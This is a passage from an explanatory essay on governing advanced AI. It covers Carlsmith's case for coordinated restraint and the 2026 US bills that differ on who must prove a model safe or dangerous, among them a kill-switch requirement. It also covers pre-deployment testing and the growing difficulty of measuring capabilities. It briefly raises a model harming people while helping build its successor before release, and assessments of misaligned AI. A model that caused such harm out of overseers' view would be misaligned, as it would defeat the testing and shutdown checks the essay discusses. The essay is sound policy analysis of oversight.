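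Every developer can make the same argument about the others. If they all accept it, nobody stops, even if they would all prefer that everyone did. The argument is therefore a better reason for rules that bind all developers than for no restriction.

Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about such rules within one country. Companies could still compete and keep their methods secret from each other, but each would submit a safety case to a neutral examiner before taking a dangerous step. Carlsmith thinks it reasonable to outlaw proceeding without the examiner's approval, and to expect safety cases at least as detailed as those for nuclear power or commercial flight.

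Between rival states this is much harder. An examiner would need to see a developer's most valuable secrets, and each state would suspect some of the examiners of working for the other. Secret projects could also catch up with a leader that has paused. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a project with a tenth of the leader's computing power would catch up in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half years. Progress would probably be slower during a pause, but the chance of secret projects catching up is one reason Carlsmith expects joint restraint to work more easily for a few years than for decades.

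A body strong enough to enforce joint restraint worldwide could abuse its power, and restraint might cause democracies to lose ground to authoritarian states. Carlsmith still supports preparing for joint restraint, but warns against requiring something like a formal proof of safety before lifting a restriction, because other threats to civilisation continue during the wait. Carlsmith's reasoning, unlike Bostrom's model of when to launch superintelligence, gives great weight to future generations. Carlsmith concludes that a delay of at least a few years would probably be worthwhile if countries could coordinate it well.

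### Who must prove what under the US proposals

American law does not yet settle who carries the burden of proof for advanced AI. According to the Internet Governance Project (2026), a June 2026 executive order created a voluntary arrangement in which developers can give the government up to 30 days to examine a powerful model before they release it to other partners. Several proposals would go further, and they divide the burden in very different ways.

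Senators Ted Cruz, Amy Klobuchar and John Thune have negotiated a bill that would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The commerce secretary could ask a developer for proof that it was taking reasonable steps, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) reports that the government could also block models it judged unsafe, and that a company could challenge that decision in federal court.

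A developer can prove that it took reasonable steps more easily than it can prove that its model is safe. It could follow every recognised precaution and still have a dangerous model, because nobody yet knows which precautions are sufficient. The test that judges apply when a developer challenges the government's decision in court also matters. Ambiguous evidence could be enough to block a model if they asked only whether the decision was reasonable, but usually would not be if they required the government to prove danger.

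Anthropic's draft bill would put nearly all the burden on the government, which could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that safety advocates considered the draft weaker than the main bill before Congress. By this standard, the Challenger engineers would have lost, because they could show that cold damaged the seals but not that the next launch would end in disaster. The word "imminent" suits AI models especially poorly, because a model may cause harm months after its release, when people have found out how to misuse it.

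The AI Kill Switch Act concerns the fallback state more than the evidence. It would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down, according to the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that the Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown in certain emergencies. Because the systems would run by default, the Act is closer to an emergency brake than to a permit. It would do little about copies of a model that others had already downloaded.

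*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three more recent proposals. All would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, but only two would clearly make developers meet a standard first.

| Proposal | Who must show what | Default | Status in early December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Senate draft | Developers, on request, that they take reasonable steps | Release, unless the government blocks it | Talks stalled in September |
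| Anthropic's draft | The government, that a catastrophic risk is imminent | Release | Leaked in October; Anthropic promised to revise part of it |
| AI Kill Switch Act | The government, that an emergency justifies a shutdown | The system runs | Introduced in the House on 23 July |
| FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations evaluate models, without binding federal safety standards | Release, unless the government blocks it | Revised version published |
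| MONITOR Act | Developers, enough to obtain approval | No release | Introduced in the Senate |
| SAFE AI Act | Developers, that a model meets government standards | No release | Discussion draft |

*Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the talks were at a standstill in late September and that Cruz said any committee vote would have to wait until after the November election. Hashim and colleagues do not include the draft from those talks among the three serious bills under consideration in December. They consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three, and it is the only one with sponsors from both parties. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used them internally as well as before release. Testing before internal use matters because a model that helps build its successor could do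 harm without ever reaching the public.

### Capabilities that are hard to measure

Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect only after 18 months. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026) that the length of software tasks models can complete in half of attempts, measured by how long the tasks take skilled humans, was doubling about every 3.6 months. If that continued for 18 months, the length would double five times, from about 27 hours for the best public models today to more than 860 hours, or about five months of full-time work.

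METR also found that relevant capabilities are becoming harder to measure, which makes the burden of proof more important. With poorer measurements, there are more cases in which nobody can prove a model either safe or dangerous. More safe models would then wait for approval under the MONITOR Act, while the government could block fewer dangerous ones under Anthropic's draft.

Tests can also come too late. Anthropic judged in November that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed its higher threshold for biological risk. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), agreed, but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists the possibility that relevant capabilities "might change suddenly with scale" as a limitation of its assessment of misaligned AI.

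One protection is a safety margin. A train starts to brake well before its movement authority ends, and a developer could likewise apply stricter safeguards before a model reached a dangerous level. Anthropic's first policy included such a margin, meant to allow for a sixfold increase in scale. In October 2024 the company reported that one set of its tests had not been designed to establish the margin, and that it could not predict the margin with confidence using its methods. A developer that cannot calculate a margin can train in smaller steps and test after each one, so that it can notice a jump in ability sooner.
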